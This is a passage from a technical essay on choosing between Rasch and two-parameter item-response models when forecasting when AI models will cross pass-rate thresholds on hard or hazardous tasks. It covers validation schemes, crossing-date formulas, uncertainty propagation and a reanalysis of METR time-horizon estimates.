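Several recent studies have fitted both item models to tests of AI capabilities. The largest is *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), who used about 100 AI models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and two benchmarks. One benchmark had 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the other had multiple-choice questions from Global MMLU in seven languages and six subject areas. They fitted the item models separately to each language in the mathematics benchmark and to each combination of language and subject in Global MMLU, which made 53 comparisons.

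The two-parameter model fitted better in all 53 comparisons. Its average loss per response was 0.389 on the mathematics problems, compared with 0.426 for the Rasch model, and 0.127 on Global MMLU, compared with 0.180. These figures come from the same responses that Dhar and colleagues used to fit the models, so they include no penalty for the two-parameter model's extra slopes.

Multiplying the improvement per response by twice the number of AI models gives a gain per slope of about 7.5 for mathematics and 10.9 for Global MMLU. These figures are approximate because the published losses depend on point estimates of ability. AIC would favour the two-parameter model on both benchmarks. BIC would too if its sample size were the number of AI models, since the required gain per slope would then be 4.6. If its sample size were the number of responses, the required gain would be about 10.1 for mathematics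 and 8.8 for Global MMLU, so BIC would favour the Rasch model for mathematics and the two-parameter model for Global MMLU.

Studies with few AI models tend to favour the Rasch model. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treated the criteria for grading written answers as items. In five of its six sets of results, which each covered 6 to 15 AI systems, both AIC and BIC favoured the Rasch model. In the sixth, which had 1,314 separate outputs, AIC favoured the two-parameter model and BIC the Rasch model.

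This pattern would appear even if slopes differed equally in every study. The error variance of a slope falls as the number of AI models rises, so the part of the gain that exceeds 1 grows in proportion to that number. With the same AdvBench slopes but fewer than about 60 AI models, AIC would favour the Rasch model. BIC, with the number of AI models as the sample size, would switch to the two-parameter model at about 270. A forecaster with 16 AI models, as in METR's original time-horizon data, should therefore expect AIC to favour the Rasch model unless the slopes differ greatly. That result would mean that there are too few data to estimate the slopes well. It would not be evidence that hard tasks have average slopes.

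Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, compared the item models by cross-validation as well as BIC. Nine AI models attempted each item 40 times. One of the four categories tested a capability, following instructions with constraints such as a length limit, and had 183 items. Wang and colleagues removed a random 10% of the combinations of AI model and item, fitted both item models to the rest, and predicted the missing pass rates:

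| Instruction following | Rasch model | Two-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| BIC on the fitted data (lower is better) | 52,196 | 50,260 |
| Log loss on the removed data (lower is better) | 3,537 | 3,979 |

BIC clearly favours the two-parameter model, but the Rasch model predicts better. The same is true in the other three categories, which concern refusals and sycophancy. Many of the fitted slopes had reached the limits of about 0.14 and 7.4 that Wang and colleagues imposed.

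The repeated attempts probably explain the conflict. The likelihood counts 40 attempts by one AI model on one item as 40 independent observations of the item's curve, although they all reflect that AI model's strengths and weaknesses. With only nine AI models, the two-parameter model can fit its slopes to those peculiarities. This improves the likelihood by far more than the BIC penalty but doesn't help predict the missing combinations. For data with many attempts and few AI models, BIC can therefore penalise the two-parameter model too little, although people usually criticise it for penalising extra parameters too heavily.

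All these criteria select one item model for a whole benchmark, and that choice may not suit the hardest items. An item that no AI model has passed adds nothing to LR, so the result depends largely on items with many passes and many failures. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of AI agents in a game engine, only seven of 84 tasks had slopes whose 95% interval lay entirely above the median slope of 1.96. For one of these seven, which AI agents passed 14% of the time, the interval ran from 5.3 to 22.9. An analyst could have good evidence that slopes differ across a benchmark and still not know the slope of any particular hard task.

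### Why the held-out unit matters

The kind of prediction that cross-validation tests depends on which data the analyst removes. If the analyst removes single responses at random, the data used for fitting still include other results for the same AI model and the same item, so the test measures interpolation.

An item model can become much better at interpolation by learning patterns that are useless for forecasting. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. On a set of logic puzzles, one AI model was right on all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", while another had exactly the opposite results. Knowing this makes it possible to fill in those two AI models' missing responses almost perfectly, but it helps little in predicting how the next release will perform.

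The Rasch and two-parameter models both assume that a more able AI model has a higher pass rate on every item, so neither includes interactions between AI models and items. Luo and colleagues added these interactions to an item model, which reduced log loss on randomly removed responses from 0.354 to 0.332 in a sample of 100 AI models. They point out that the removed responses came from the same AI models and items used to fit the model.

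Removing whole items is a harder test because the item models then have no results from which to estimate a missing item's difficulty or slope. The analyst must predict these from other information, such as human working time or the text of the task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) does this for the Rasch model. It first fits the difficulties to AI agents' results and then uses them as the target for a separate prediction method. With the two-parameter model, the analyst would have to predict the slope as well.

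Slopes may be especially hard to predict for new items. When Dhar and colleagues compared the same mathematics problems in different languages, the average rank correlation was 0.10 for slopes and 0.48 for difficulties. Within one language, slopes estimated from two separate halves of the AI models had a correlation of 0.61, so noise in the estimates is not the main reason for the low correlation between languages. If translating a problem changes its slope this much, the slopes of existing cyber tasks may be a poor guide to the slope of a new one. Removing a whole family of related tasks would test this directly, because near-copies of a removed task could not help to predict it.

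A third option is to remove some AI models and estimate the item parameters from the results of the rest. The analyst then estimates a removed model's ability from some of its results and predicts the others. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) uses a similar procedure to reduce computation on coding benchmarks. It fits the two-parameter model to results from reference systems, with a prior that pulls slopes towards 1, and then estimates a new system's benchmark score from a few tasks.

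Dhar and colleagues fitted both item models to 80% of their AI models and used each to choose the most informative half of the items. They then compared how the other 20% ranked on those items with how they ranked on the full benchmark. The median rank correlation for Global MMLU was 1.00 with the Rasch model and 0.83 with the two-parameter model, and for mathematics it was 0.97 and 0.95. This is some evidence that slopes carry over poorly to new AI models, but the study tested how well each item model selects items, and an item model can do that well without predicting pass rates accurately.

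Rankings are a weak criterion for a forecaster because two item models can rank current AI models the same way and still predict very different pass rates for a stronger one. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods, including both item models, on olympiad mathematics. With 80 attempts per question, most methods ranked the 20 AI models in nearly the same order.

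AI models removed at random also tend to lie within the ability range of those that remain, whereas a forecast concerns AI models beyond it. Take the earlier item with a slope of 2, which the best current AI model, at ability 0, passes 5% of the time. If an analyst uses a Rasch curve through that point instead, the cost in extra log loss per attempt depends on where the test is made:

| Ability of the AI model | True pass rate | Rasch prediction | Extra log loss |
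|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.005 |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 74% | 28% | 0.46 |

The mistake worsens predictions about 90 times as much at ability 2 as at ability −1. Cross-validation on today's AI models would barely detect it. The same would be true if the slope were really 1 and a two-parameter fit had estimated it as 2.

### A forward test

The most relevant test is therefore to pretend that it is an earlier date and predict what happened next. Benchmarks that AI models have since mastered are good material, because their hardest items now have known crossing dates. The test could run as follows:

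1. **Choose a cutoff date.** Use only AI models released before it for fitting. The gap between the cutoff and the later AI models should be about as long as the forecasts of interest, such as one or two years.
2. **Choose the hard items from the early results.** For example, take every item that the best early AI models passed less than 10% of the time. Items that later AI models still fail must stay in the test. Choosing only items that they eventually passed would favour steep slopes.
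3. **Fit the competing item models to the same data.** The comparison should include the Rasch model, the two-parameter model and a hierarchical model.
4. **Predict the later pass rates twice.** In the first version, estimate each later AI model's ability from its results on other items, and use that ability to predict its results on the hard ones. In the second, forecast ability from the trend before the cutoff.
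5. **Score the predictions.** Use log loss for the pass rates and the number of months between the predicted and actual crossing dates.

The first version in step 4 tests the item model alone. In the second, an unexpected jump in ability could make every predicted crossing date too late, and the item model with the steepest slopes might score best only because its error offset the error in the trend. A forecaster still needs the second version because it tests the complete method. Ho and colleagues' check of a September 2024 forecast, described earlier, tested the trend but not the choice of item model.

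Suppose the best early AI model passes a hard item 5% of the time and ability rises by one unit a year. The Rasch model uses a slope of 1, and the two-parameter model estimates 1.5. After two years, the Rasch model predicts a pass rate of 28% and the two-parameter model predicts 51%. If the best AI model then passes 15 of 20 attempts, the log loss per attempt is 1.04 for the Rasch model and 0.68 for the two-parameter model. If the pass rate reaches 50% after a year and a half, the Rasch forecast of that date is about 17 months late and the two-parameter forecast is about 6 months late.

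The two scores can rank the item models differently, because log loss penalises confident mistakes severely. If a lucky early pass led to an estimated slope of 4, the two-parameter model would predict a pass rate of 99% after two years. If the best AI model then passed only 5 of 20 attempts, the two-parameter model's log loss would be 3.8 per attempt, compared with 0.57 for the Rasch model. A few such items could dominate the average over a benchmark, so the results should include each item's score as well as the total.

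Some items will not have crossed the threshold by the end of the test. Their crossing dates are unknown, but a forecast that they would cross earlier was wrong by at least the time between the predicted date and the end of the test. Leaving these items out would hide these errors.

Testing conditions also have to stay the same. If later AI models have seen the answers in their training data, or have better tools and more time per attempt, their pass rates can jump for reasons unrelated to the ability that the scale measures. Steep slopes would then score well in the forward test even if they misdescribe how pass rates rise with ability. Private items and a fixed testing procedure reduce this problem, but a forecaster who wants to predict what AI models can do with the best available tools would need to use the improved tools on the easier items too.

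A forward test with thousands of responses may still provide little independent evidence, because AI models released around the same time tend to improve together and related tasks often become possible together. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole groups of AI models and whole task families instead of single responses. Repeating the test with several cutoff dates helps, though the periods overlap and each AI model may appear in several of them.

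None of the comparisons above tested how well the Rasch and two-parameter models predict the results of later, stronger AI models. They show that slopes often differ among items that AI models sometimes pass, and that estimating them from only a few AI models can make predictions worse. Only such a test can show which effect matters more for the hard items in a forecast.

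## From pass-rate curve to crossing date

Until someone runs a forward test, forecasters must choose an item model without knowing which predicts better. How much that choice changes the predicted crossing date depends on the pass rate they ask about and what they already know about the task.

Suppose the best AI model has ability θ₀ today and the frontier gains g units a year, so that its ability after t years is θ₀ + gt. Under the two-parameter model, an item reaches a chosen pass rate p* at an ability of b + logit(p*)/a. The wait in years is therefore

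t = (b + logit(p*)/a − θ₀)/g.

This formula needs the item's difficulty, b. For a hard task, a forecaster is more likely to know today's pass rate, p₀. Since logit(p₀) = a(θ₀ − b), the formula becomes

t = (logit(p*) − logit(p₀))/(a·g).

Both formulas give the same date if the slope is right but different dates if it is wrong, because the first holds the difficulty fixed and the second holds today's pass rate fixed.

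### When the difficulty is known

The logit of 50% is zero, so the slope drops out of the first formula when the threshold is 50%. For higher thresholds the logit is positive, and a shallow slope delays the crossing. For lower thresholds it is negative, and a shallow slope brings the crossing forward. Take an item whose difficulty is 2.94 units above the best AI model's ability, with the frontier gaining one unit a year:

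| Slope | Pass rate today | Years to 20% | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.2 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

School examiners meet the same effect when they decide what score shows that a pupil can answer a question. *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping* (Kolstad, 2018) gives the example of two questions with difficulties of 205 and 235 on a scale from 100 to 400. If examiners require a 65% chance of success instead of 50%, the scores needed rise to 226 and 279. The gap between the questions grows from 30 points to 53 because the harder one has a shallower slope.

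Low thresholds matter for hazardous tasks because an attacker can often try again. With 20 independent attempts, a pass rate of 3.4% gives even odds of at least one success. In the table's example, the best AI model passed that level almost four years ago if the slope is 0.5, passed it about five months ago if the slope is 1, and will pass it in 1.3 years if the slope is 2. Real attempts by one AI model tend to succeed or fail together, so an attacker would need a pass rate somewhat higher than 3.4% for even odds.

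### When today's pass rate is known

Now suppose the forecaster knows that the best AI model passes the item 5% of the time, and the frontier again gains one unit a year:

| Slope | Years to 20% | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

A steeper slope now means an earlier crossing date for every threshold above 5%, and doubling the slope halves the wait. The wait until the 50% crossing varies by a factor of four, although it did not depend on the slope when the difficulty was known.

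Slopes this far apart are realistic. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* reports a median slope of 2.63 for questions on computer science and AI and 0.77 for engineering. If two questions with those slopes had the same pass rate today, the engineering question would take 3.4 times as long to reach any given higher pass rate. Engineering also had the highest median difficulty, so hard questions do not always have steep slopes.

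Both formulas give the same time between two thresholds. Going from 50% to 80% takes 1.39/(a·g) years, whatever the item's difficulty. The updated version of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* illustrates this with forecasts for tasks of typical difficulty for their length. With steady growth in ability, tasks that take a person a month reach 80% five months after they reach 50%, and so do tasks that would take 125 years. With accelerating growth, the gap shrinks to three months for the month-long tasks and two months for the 125-year tasks, because ability is rising faster by the time AI models reach the longer tasks.

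### Why only the product of slope and growth matters

The second formula contains the slope only in the product a·g, the number of logits the item gains each year. Because the ability scale has no fixed unit, a forecaster cannot use a slope of 2 to estimate a date without also knowing how fast ability grows on the same scale.

Suppose the average trend item, meaning an item used to set the ability trend, gains G logits a year. An item r times as steep gains r·G logits a year. The Rasch model assumes r = 1, so if it starts from the correct current pass rate and the correct G, its predicted wait is r times the true wait. If a Rasch model forecasts 2.9 years, the true wait should be about 2.0 years when r is 1.5 and 5.9 years when r is 0.5. The Rasch forecast is right if hard tasks and trend items are equally steep, however steep they are.

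The slope and the growth rate also have to come from the same fit, because a fit's scale can be arbitrary. In the hierarchical two-parameter fit in *OpenGameEval*, the scale of the estimates depended on the prior but the order of the tasks did not, so the paper relies on rankings of slopes and difficulties. A forecaster can't get a date from rankings, but the arbitrary scale cancels out when the slope is multiplied by a growth rate from the same fit. If the growth rate came from another fit whose scale was twice as wide, the wait would be wrong by a factor of two.

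In principle, a forecaster could measure the product without an ability scale by plotting the logit of the item's pass rate for the best AI models against their release dates. If the pass rate was 1.9% a year ago and is 5% now, the logit has risen by one in a year. But with 100 attempts at each date, the standard error is almost as large as the gain, as the earlier example with these pass rates showed. Nguyen and Fithian draw a related plot from fitted probabilities, with a curve for each of several task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Because their item model gives all tasks the same slope, the plot can't show whether the odds on one task are growing unusually fast.

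### What the Rasch model gets right about an item

A fitted Rasch model doesn't reproduce an item's true difficulty or the best AI model's pass rate exactly. If the abilities are known, the maximum-likelihood difficulty is the value of b for which

Σ σ(θ − b) = number of passes on the item,

where the sum runs over all attempts. The fit gets the item's total passes right and may get everything else wrong.

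Suppose five AI models have abilities of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, and each attempts every item equally often. If an item has difficulty −2, in the middle of the group, fitting the Rasch model gives the correct difficulty whatever the item's true slope, because the errors above and below the middle cancel. As in the known-difficulty case, the predicted date for a 50% pass rate is right, but the dates for high thresholds can still be badly wrong. With a true slope of 0.5 and growth of one unit a year, the best AI model reaches a 90% pass rate in 2.4 years, while the Rasch model predicts 0.2 years.

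For an item harder than any of the AI models can usually pass, the Rasch forecast is closer to the known-rate case. Here are two such items, which the best AI model passes 5% of the time:

| True slope | Expected passes, 100 attempts by each AI model | True years to 50% | Years to 50%, Rasch fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

A Rasch curve drawn through the 5% pass rate would give 2.9 years for both items. The fitted Rasch model does slightly worse and puts the items in the wrong order. Weaker AI models sometimes pass the shallow item but almost never pass the steep one, so the fitted model gives the steep item a higher difficulty, even though frontier models will master it more than four years earlier.

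*Multimodal Test Item Parameter Prediction From Text, Images, and Metadata* compares Rasch difficulty to the intercept of the two-parameter model, which describes how hard the item is for a test-taker of ability 0, usually the average. In a forecast, the average AI model may be several years behind the frontier. Dropping old, weak AI models from the fit of a hard item would bring the Rasch curve closer to the frontier's actual pass rate but would not correct the slope.

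### Carrying the uncertainty through

When today's pass rate is known, the wait is inversely proportional to the slope, so uncertainty about the slope makes the wait uncertain by the same factor. Suppose the logarithm of the slope is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The median slope is then 1, and 90% of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3. For an item with a 5% pass rate today and growth in ability of one unit a year, the median wait for a 50% pass rate is 2.9 years, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 6.7 years.

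The range is lopsided because halving the slope adds 2.9 years, while doubling it subtracts only 1.5. The average wait is 3.3 years, longer than the median. There is still about a 22% chance of crossing within two years, which people deciding when safeguards must be ready would miss if they saw only the Rasch date of 2.9 years.

With a log standard deviation of 0.5, an item at the 95th percentile of slope is about five times as steep as one at the 5th. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found roughly a tenfold spread within each safety benchmark, partly due to chance. Slopes varied less in the large testing programme on which Fu, Ho and Tan based their simulations in *Item Parameter Estimation of the 2PL IRT Model With Fixed Ability Estimates*. Their mean was 1.23 and their standard deviation 0.44, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of 0.35 and would narrow the range for the wait to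 between 1.7 and 5.2 years. That range may be too narrow for hazardous tasks, because test developers discard questions that separate test-takers poorly and nobody selects hazardous tasks that way.

The growth rate is uncertain too. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that time horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That is a log standard deviation of only 0.08. The table compares its effect with those of the other uncertainties on the 2.9-year wait:

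| Uncertain quantity | Assumption | 90% range for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | log standard deviation of 0.5 | 1.3 to 6.7 years |
| Today's pass rate | 5 passes in 100 attempts | 2.2 to 3.7 years |
| Growth rate | log standard deviation of 0.08 | 2.6 to 3.4 years |
| All three | independent errors | 1.2 to 7.0 years |

The slope accounts for nearly all of the combined range. But according to the reanalysis, the interval for the growth rate is too narrow because it treats human working times as known exactly. Estimates from other data also fall outside this interval. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts growth in time horizons at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every 3.5 months. *BRIDGE* (2026), which fits a two-parameter model to several benchmarks, finds a doubling about every six months. If a 4.3-month doubling time gives a wait of 2.9 years, these doubling times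 give waits of 2.4 and 4.1 years.

The shape of the trend matters more for distant dates. In the reanalysis, replacing steady growth with accelerating growth brings the 50% date forward by ten months for one-month tasks and by about two and a half years for 125-year tasks. A trend that levels off almost never reaches either task length. A forecast should therefore include the probability that no crossing happens, which a range of dates leaves out.

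Uncertainty about difficulty matters most when nobody has run the task and the forecaster has to infer its difficulty from human working time. An error in difficulty shifts the date for every threshold by the same amount, the error divided by g. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that is almost ten months of progress, so the 90% range is about 16 months either way. A statistician who works with METR replied that some of this scatter probably comes from tasks whose human times were only estimated. An error that affects all tasks alike is less serious. METR thinks correcting one such error might lower leading AI models' 50% horizons by about 30%, which would delay a crossing by only about two months.

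Converting working time to difficulty also becomes less reliable for long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to expect the roughly linear relationship found elsewhere to continue past 30 hours, about the length of the longest tasks in METR's data.

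These errors are rarely independent. A fit that stretches the ability scale raises g and lowers every slope, so treating their errors as independent would exaggerate the uncertainty in their product. Bayesian software avoids this by producing thousands of complete sets of plausible parameters. For each set, the forecaster extends the ability trend and finds the date when it reaches b + logit(p*)/a, using the slope a and difficulty b from the same set. The forecast is the distribution of these dates.

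### Sets of tasks and single decisive tasks

Many thresholds apply to the average pass rate on a set of tasks. Differences in slope then partly cancel, because steep tasks run ahead of the Rasch forecast and shallow ones fall behind it. Suppose a large set of tasks all have a 5% pass rate today, and their slopes follow the log-normal distribution above:

| Average pass rate | Years, all slopes equal to 1 | Years, varying slopes |
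|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 5.1 |

The 50% date barely changes. The steep tasks bring the 20% date forward by about four months, and the shallow ones delay the 80% date by nine months. With 20 tasks, chance differences in their slopes give the 50% date a 90% range of roughly 2.2 to 3.3 years, compared with 1.3 to 6.7 years for a single task.

This cancellation works only for differences between the tasks. If hazardous tasks as a group are 1.5 times as steep as the items that set the ability trend, the 50% date for the whole set moves from 2.8 years to 1.8, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't correct the shift. A forecaster using a set still has to estimate its average relative slope. If the logarithm of that average has a standard deviation of 0.3, the 90% range for the date is 1.7 to 4.5 years, however many tasks the set contains.

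Other thresholds depend on one task, such as getting from an ordinary user's account to control of a whole network. With only one task, differences in slope can't cancel out across tasks, so the full range for a single slope applies.

Rules that combine tasks can turn uncertainty about slopes into a systematic error. For example, five tasks might each have a 5% pass rate today, with slopes drawn independently from the same distribution. If the danger arises when any one of them reaches 50%, the steepest task sets the date, and the median wait is 1.7 years. If all five must reach 50%, the shallowest sets the date, and the median wait is 5.2 years. A Rasch forecast that starts from today's pass rates gives 2.9 years in both cases. Before averaging pass rates across a set of tasks, evaluators should therefore decide whether the hazard requires any one, most or all of them.

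### How to report a crossing date

A reader can judge the effect of the item model only if the forecast shows it. The following procedure does so without much extra work:

1. Define the event before fitting anything. The definition should cover the tasks, the tools and time allowed, the number of attempts, and whether the threshold applies to an average or to a particular task.
2. Choose several pass rates, such as 20%, 50% and 80%, and keep them whatever dates they produce. Kolstad describes how US testing officials first used 80% as the mark of mastery, moved to 65% when too few mathematics questions qualified at the top level, and later used 50% for a similar reason. He favours 50% himself, but one alternative he lists is to choose the level by weighing false positives against false negatives for each use of the results. For a dangerous capability, a late warning may cost more than an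 early one, which favours including a low threshold.
3. Publish the number of passes and attempts for each AI model on each hazardous task, so that others can try a different slope.
4. Estimate abilities from the other items, then hold them fixed while fitting the hazardous tasks. Fu and colleagues describe a testing programme that adds new questions to its scale in this way, and cite a comparison in which the method worked best with priors on the item parameters. It also stops a few lucky passes on hard tasks from altering the ability trend.
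5. Fit the Rasch model, the two-parameter model and a hierarchical model, and give the dates under all three. Include each hazardous task's relative slope with its range.
6. State the slope prior and what it implies for the date.
7. Give the probability of crossing by a few fixed dates, including the chance of no crossing within the forecast period.

Step 6 matters because a seemingly harmless prior can determine the answer when passes are few. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) uses a hierarchical prior in which both the average log slope and the spread around it are uncertain. Before any data, the log slope has a standard deviation of 1.4. For the item with a 2.9-year wait, moving the log slope one standard deviation either way gives a wait of 0.7 to 12 years, so a useful forecast needs other items to narrow that range.

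Confusing the two scales of a log-normal prior can also do damage. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of entering the ordinary mean and standard deviation of the slopes, 1.23 and 0.44, where the formula requires those of their logarithms. This mistake raises the average slope under the prior to about 3.8. With 1,000 test-takers, it could be harmless or even helpful, depending on how the researchers had estimated ability. For a task with almost no passes, it would cut the predicted wait to about a third of what the correct prior would give.

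The dates themselves fit in a small table. Suppose the best AI model passes a task 5% of the time, ability grows by one unit a year, and the task's own results suggest a slope of 2, with a standard error of 0.86 for the log slope. The hierarchical model assumes that log slopes vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For simplicity, all three curves pass through today's 5%:

| Pass rate | Rasch model | Two-parameter model | Hierarchical model, median and 90% range |
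|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years (0.6 to 2.7) |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years (1.2 to 5.0) |
| 80% | 4.3 years | 2.2 years | 3.6 years (1.8 to 7.4) |

The hierarchical model gives about a 31% chance of reaching 50% within two years. The Rasch date alone would suggest that this won't happen, while the two-parameter date alone would suggest that it will.

Readers may also mistake a crossing date for the first date on which AI models can do the task at all. Kolstad describes a similar mistake in newspaper coverage of the 1992 US adult literacy survey, which placed each question at the score that gave an 80% chance of answering it correctly. Only 52% of adults reached the score for one sample question, about repairing an appliance, but 72% answered it correctly. The *New York Times* reported that about half of those tested could not answer anything harder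 than samples like this one. Readers could make the same mistake with a forecast that gives only an 80% date, since AI models will have been passing the task regularly for some time by then.

Forecasters should also register their dates in advance and score them later. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) calls for registered forecasts of AI performance because almost nobody records such predictions, let alone scores them. Nguyen and Fithian use a score that suits crossing dates because it depends only on whether a predicted pass rate is above or below the threshold. For an 80% threshold, a forecast that the AI model has crossed it receives a penalty of 0.8 for every failure, and a forecast that it has not receives a penalty of 0.2 for every pass. If the best AI model passes 14 of 20 attempts on the predicted date, the forecast that it has crossed receives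 a total penalty of 4.8, and the opposite forecast receives 2.8. A single threshold gives a noisy score, so Nguyen and Fithian average over thresholds up to five percentage points on either side.

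## How much slope assumptions have moved published estimates

Published forecasts seldom give dates under two assumptions about slopes. METR has come closest, but it compared slopes for AI models, not for tasks. Other researchers have estimated a slope for each task or benchmark and published enough numbers for a reader to work out how much those slopes affect a forecast date.

### One slope for each AI model or one for all

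In March 2026, METR compared its usual method, which gives each AI model its own 50% horizon and slope, with eleven alternatives. Its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR removed one AI model's results on one family, refitted the curve, predicted the missing results, and repeated this for every AI model and family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. METR concludes that a separate slope for each AI model isn't worth the noise it adds.

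METR tried the common slope after finding a mistake in its code, which had penalized the square of each slope and so pulled every slope towards zero. METR had no good reason to prefer slopes near zero, but thought it might make sense to pull them towards their average. Predictions kept improving as METR strengthened this pull, up to the limit where every AI model has the same slope.

The mistake shows how the slope affects a 50% horizon. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, and the strongest AI models pass most of them, so their 50% horizons depend on how quickly the curve falls near the end of the data. A curve that is too shallow makes these horizons too long. For weak models, which fail most of the tasks, it tends to make them too short. The penalty therefore widened the gap between strong and weak models and probably made growth look slightly faster than it was. Correcting the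 mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about six weeks of progress if horizons double every 4.3 months.

Switching to a common slope has a larger effect. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the AI model with the longest 50% horizon at the time, follow from a table in which METR corrects horizons for errors in task length. The table gives each corrected horizon and its percentage change. With a common slope, for example, the corrected 50% horizon is 7 hours 51 minutes, 6% less than before the correction, so the original was about 8.4 hours. The last column below assumes a doubling time of 4.3 months:

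| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Own slope | Common slope | Effect of the common slope on a crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all tasks | 12 hours | 8.4 hours | two months later |
| 80%, all tasks | 70 minutes | 96 minutes | two months earlier |
| 50%, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 5.8 hours | six weeks later |
| 80%, private tasks only | 51 minutes | 65 minutes | six weeks earlier |
| 50%, all tasks, corrected | 7.6 hours | 7.9 hours | five days earlier |
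| 80%, all tasks, corrected | 76 minutes | 90 minutes | one month earlier |

Before the correction, the 50% and 80% dates move in opposite directions because the common slope is steeper than Opus 4.6's own. A steeper slope brings the two horizons closer together. Their ratio implies a slope of 0.59 for Opus 4.6 and 0.84 for the common curve, and the latter is close to the average of 0.86 that Hilton found in older data.

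METR's correction nearly removes the difference at 50%. METR estimated it by adding random errors to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to lengths with no error. Much of the apparent disagreement about slopes may therefore come from uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The correction is rough, however, because when METR added about as much error as the data probably already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

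The two-month delay also assumes that the growth rate is the same under either curve. However, a common slope lowers Opus 4.6's horizon more than those of earlier AI models, because Opus 4.6 is closest to the end of the task suite, and this flattens the trend. A crude trend through two points, GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, shows roughly how much this adds to the delay. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in March 2023. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours nearly three years later, the doubling time was 4.5 months, and a horizon of one working month (167 hours) would follow 17 months after Opus 4.6. If it reached only 8.4 hours, the doubling time was 4.9 months and the wait would be 21 months, which makes the delay almost four months instead of two.

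Because only two numbers are estimated for each AI model, the same slope has to fit both short and long tasks. METR has pointed out that an AI model that gets better at tasks it passes 20% of the time can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR would prefer a more flexible curve when there are enough tasks, but its own suite is too small to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

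METR left separate task slopes untested, so none of these results shows how far a two-parameter model would move the same dates.

### A slope for each METR task

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted a two-parameter model to METR's data. A task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, but each task can be harder or easier than its length suggests. Moss combined the model with four possible trends in ability: a straight line, a quadratic that accelerates, a power law that can accelerate or slow down, and a curve that levels off.

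The four versions have ELPD-LOO scores within about six points of each other, or about three when Moss added METR's older data. Yet they give very different mean dates for tasks that take a person a month or 125 years:

| Trend in ability | Task length | 50% | 80%, typical task | 80%, average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | one month | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
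| Straight line | 125 years | July 2032 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| Quadratic | one month | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Quadratic | 125 years | December 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| Power law | one month | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Power law | 125 years | June 2030 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

The table omits the curve that levels off, which almost never reaches either length. For 125-year tasks at a 50% success rate, the 95% intervals overlap, running from June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. All four versions use the same item formula, so the differences between their dates come from the trend, not the slopes.

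Moss did not fit an equal-slope version for comparison, but the table allows a rough estimate of the tasks' slopes. With a straight-line trend, horizons grow by a factor of about 2.2 in the five months that a typical task takes to go from a 50% to an 80% chance of success. That implies a slope of about 1.7 when difficulty is measured in natural logarithms of working time, about twice the common slope of 0.84 in METR's data.

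The two slopes are consistent because METR's curve is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. With the spread of difficulty Moss found, the averaging formula given earlier converts a slope of 1.7 for single tasks into about 0.88 for the average.

A forecaster who confuses these slopes can make a large error. Suppose the best AI model passes a task 5% of the time, and horizons double every 4.3 months. The pass rate reaches 50% in about 11 months with a slope of 1.7, but in about 22 months with METR's common slope of 0.84. The second estimate is mistaken because it applies a slope that describes a varied set of tasks to a single task.

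Moss mentions more complicated versions, in which slopes vary by both task and AI model, or change over time, but doubts that they would change the results much. That may be right for the time horizons in the table, but the forecast for a single hard task depends directly on that task's slope.

### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

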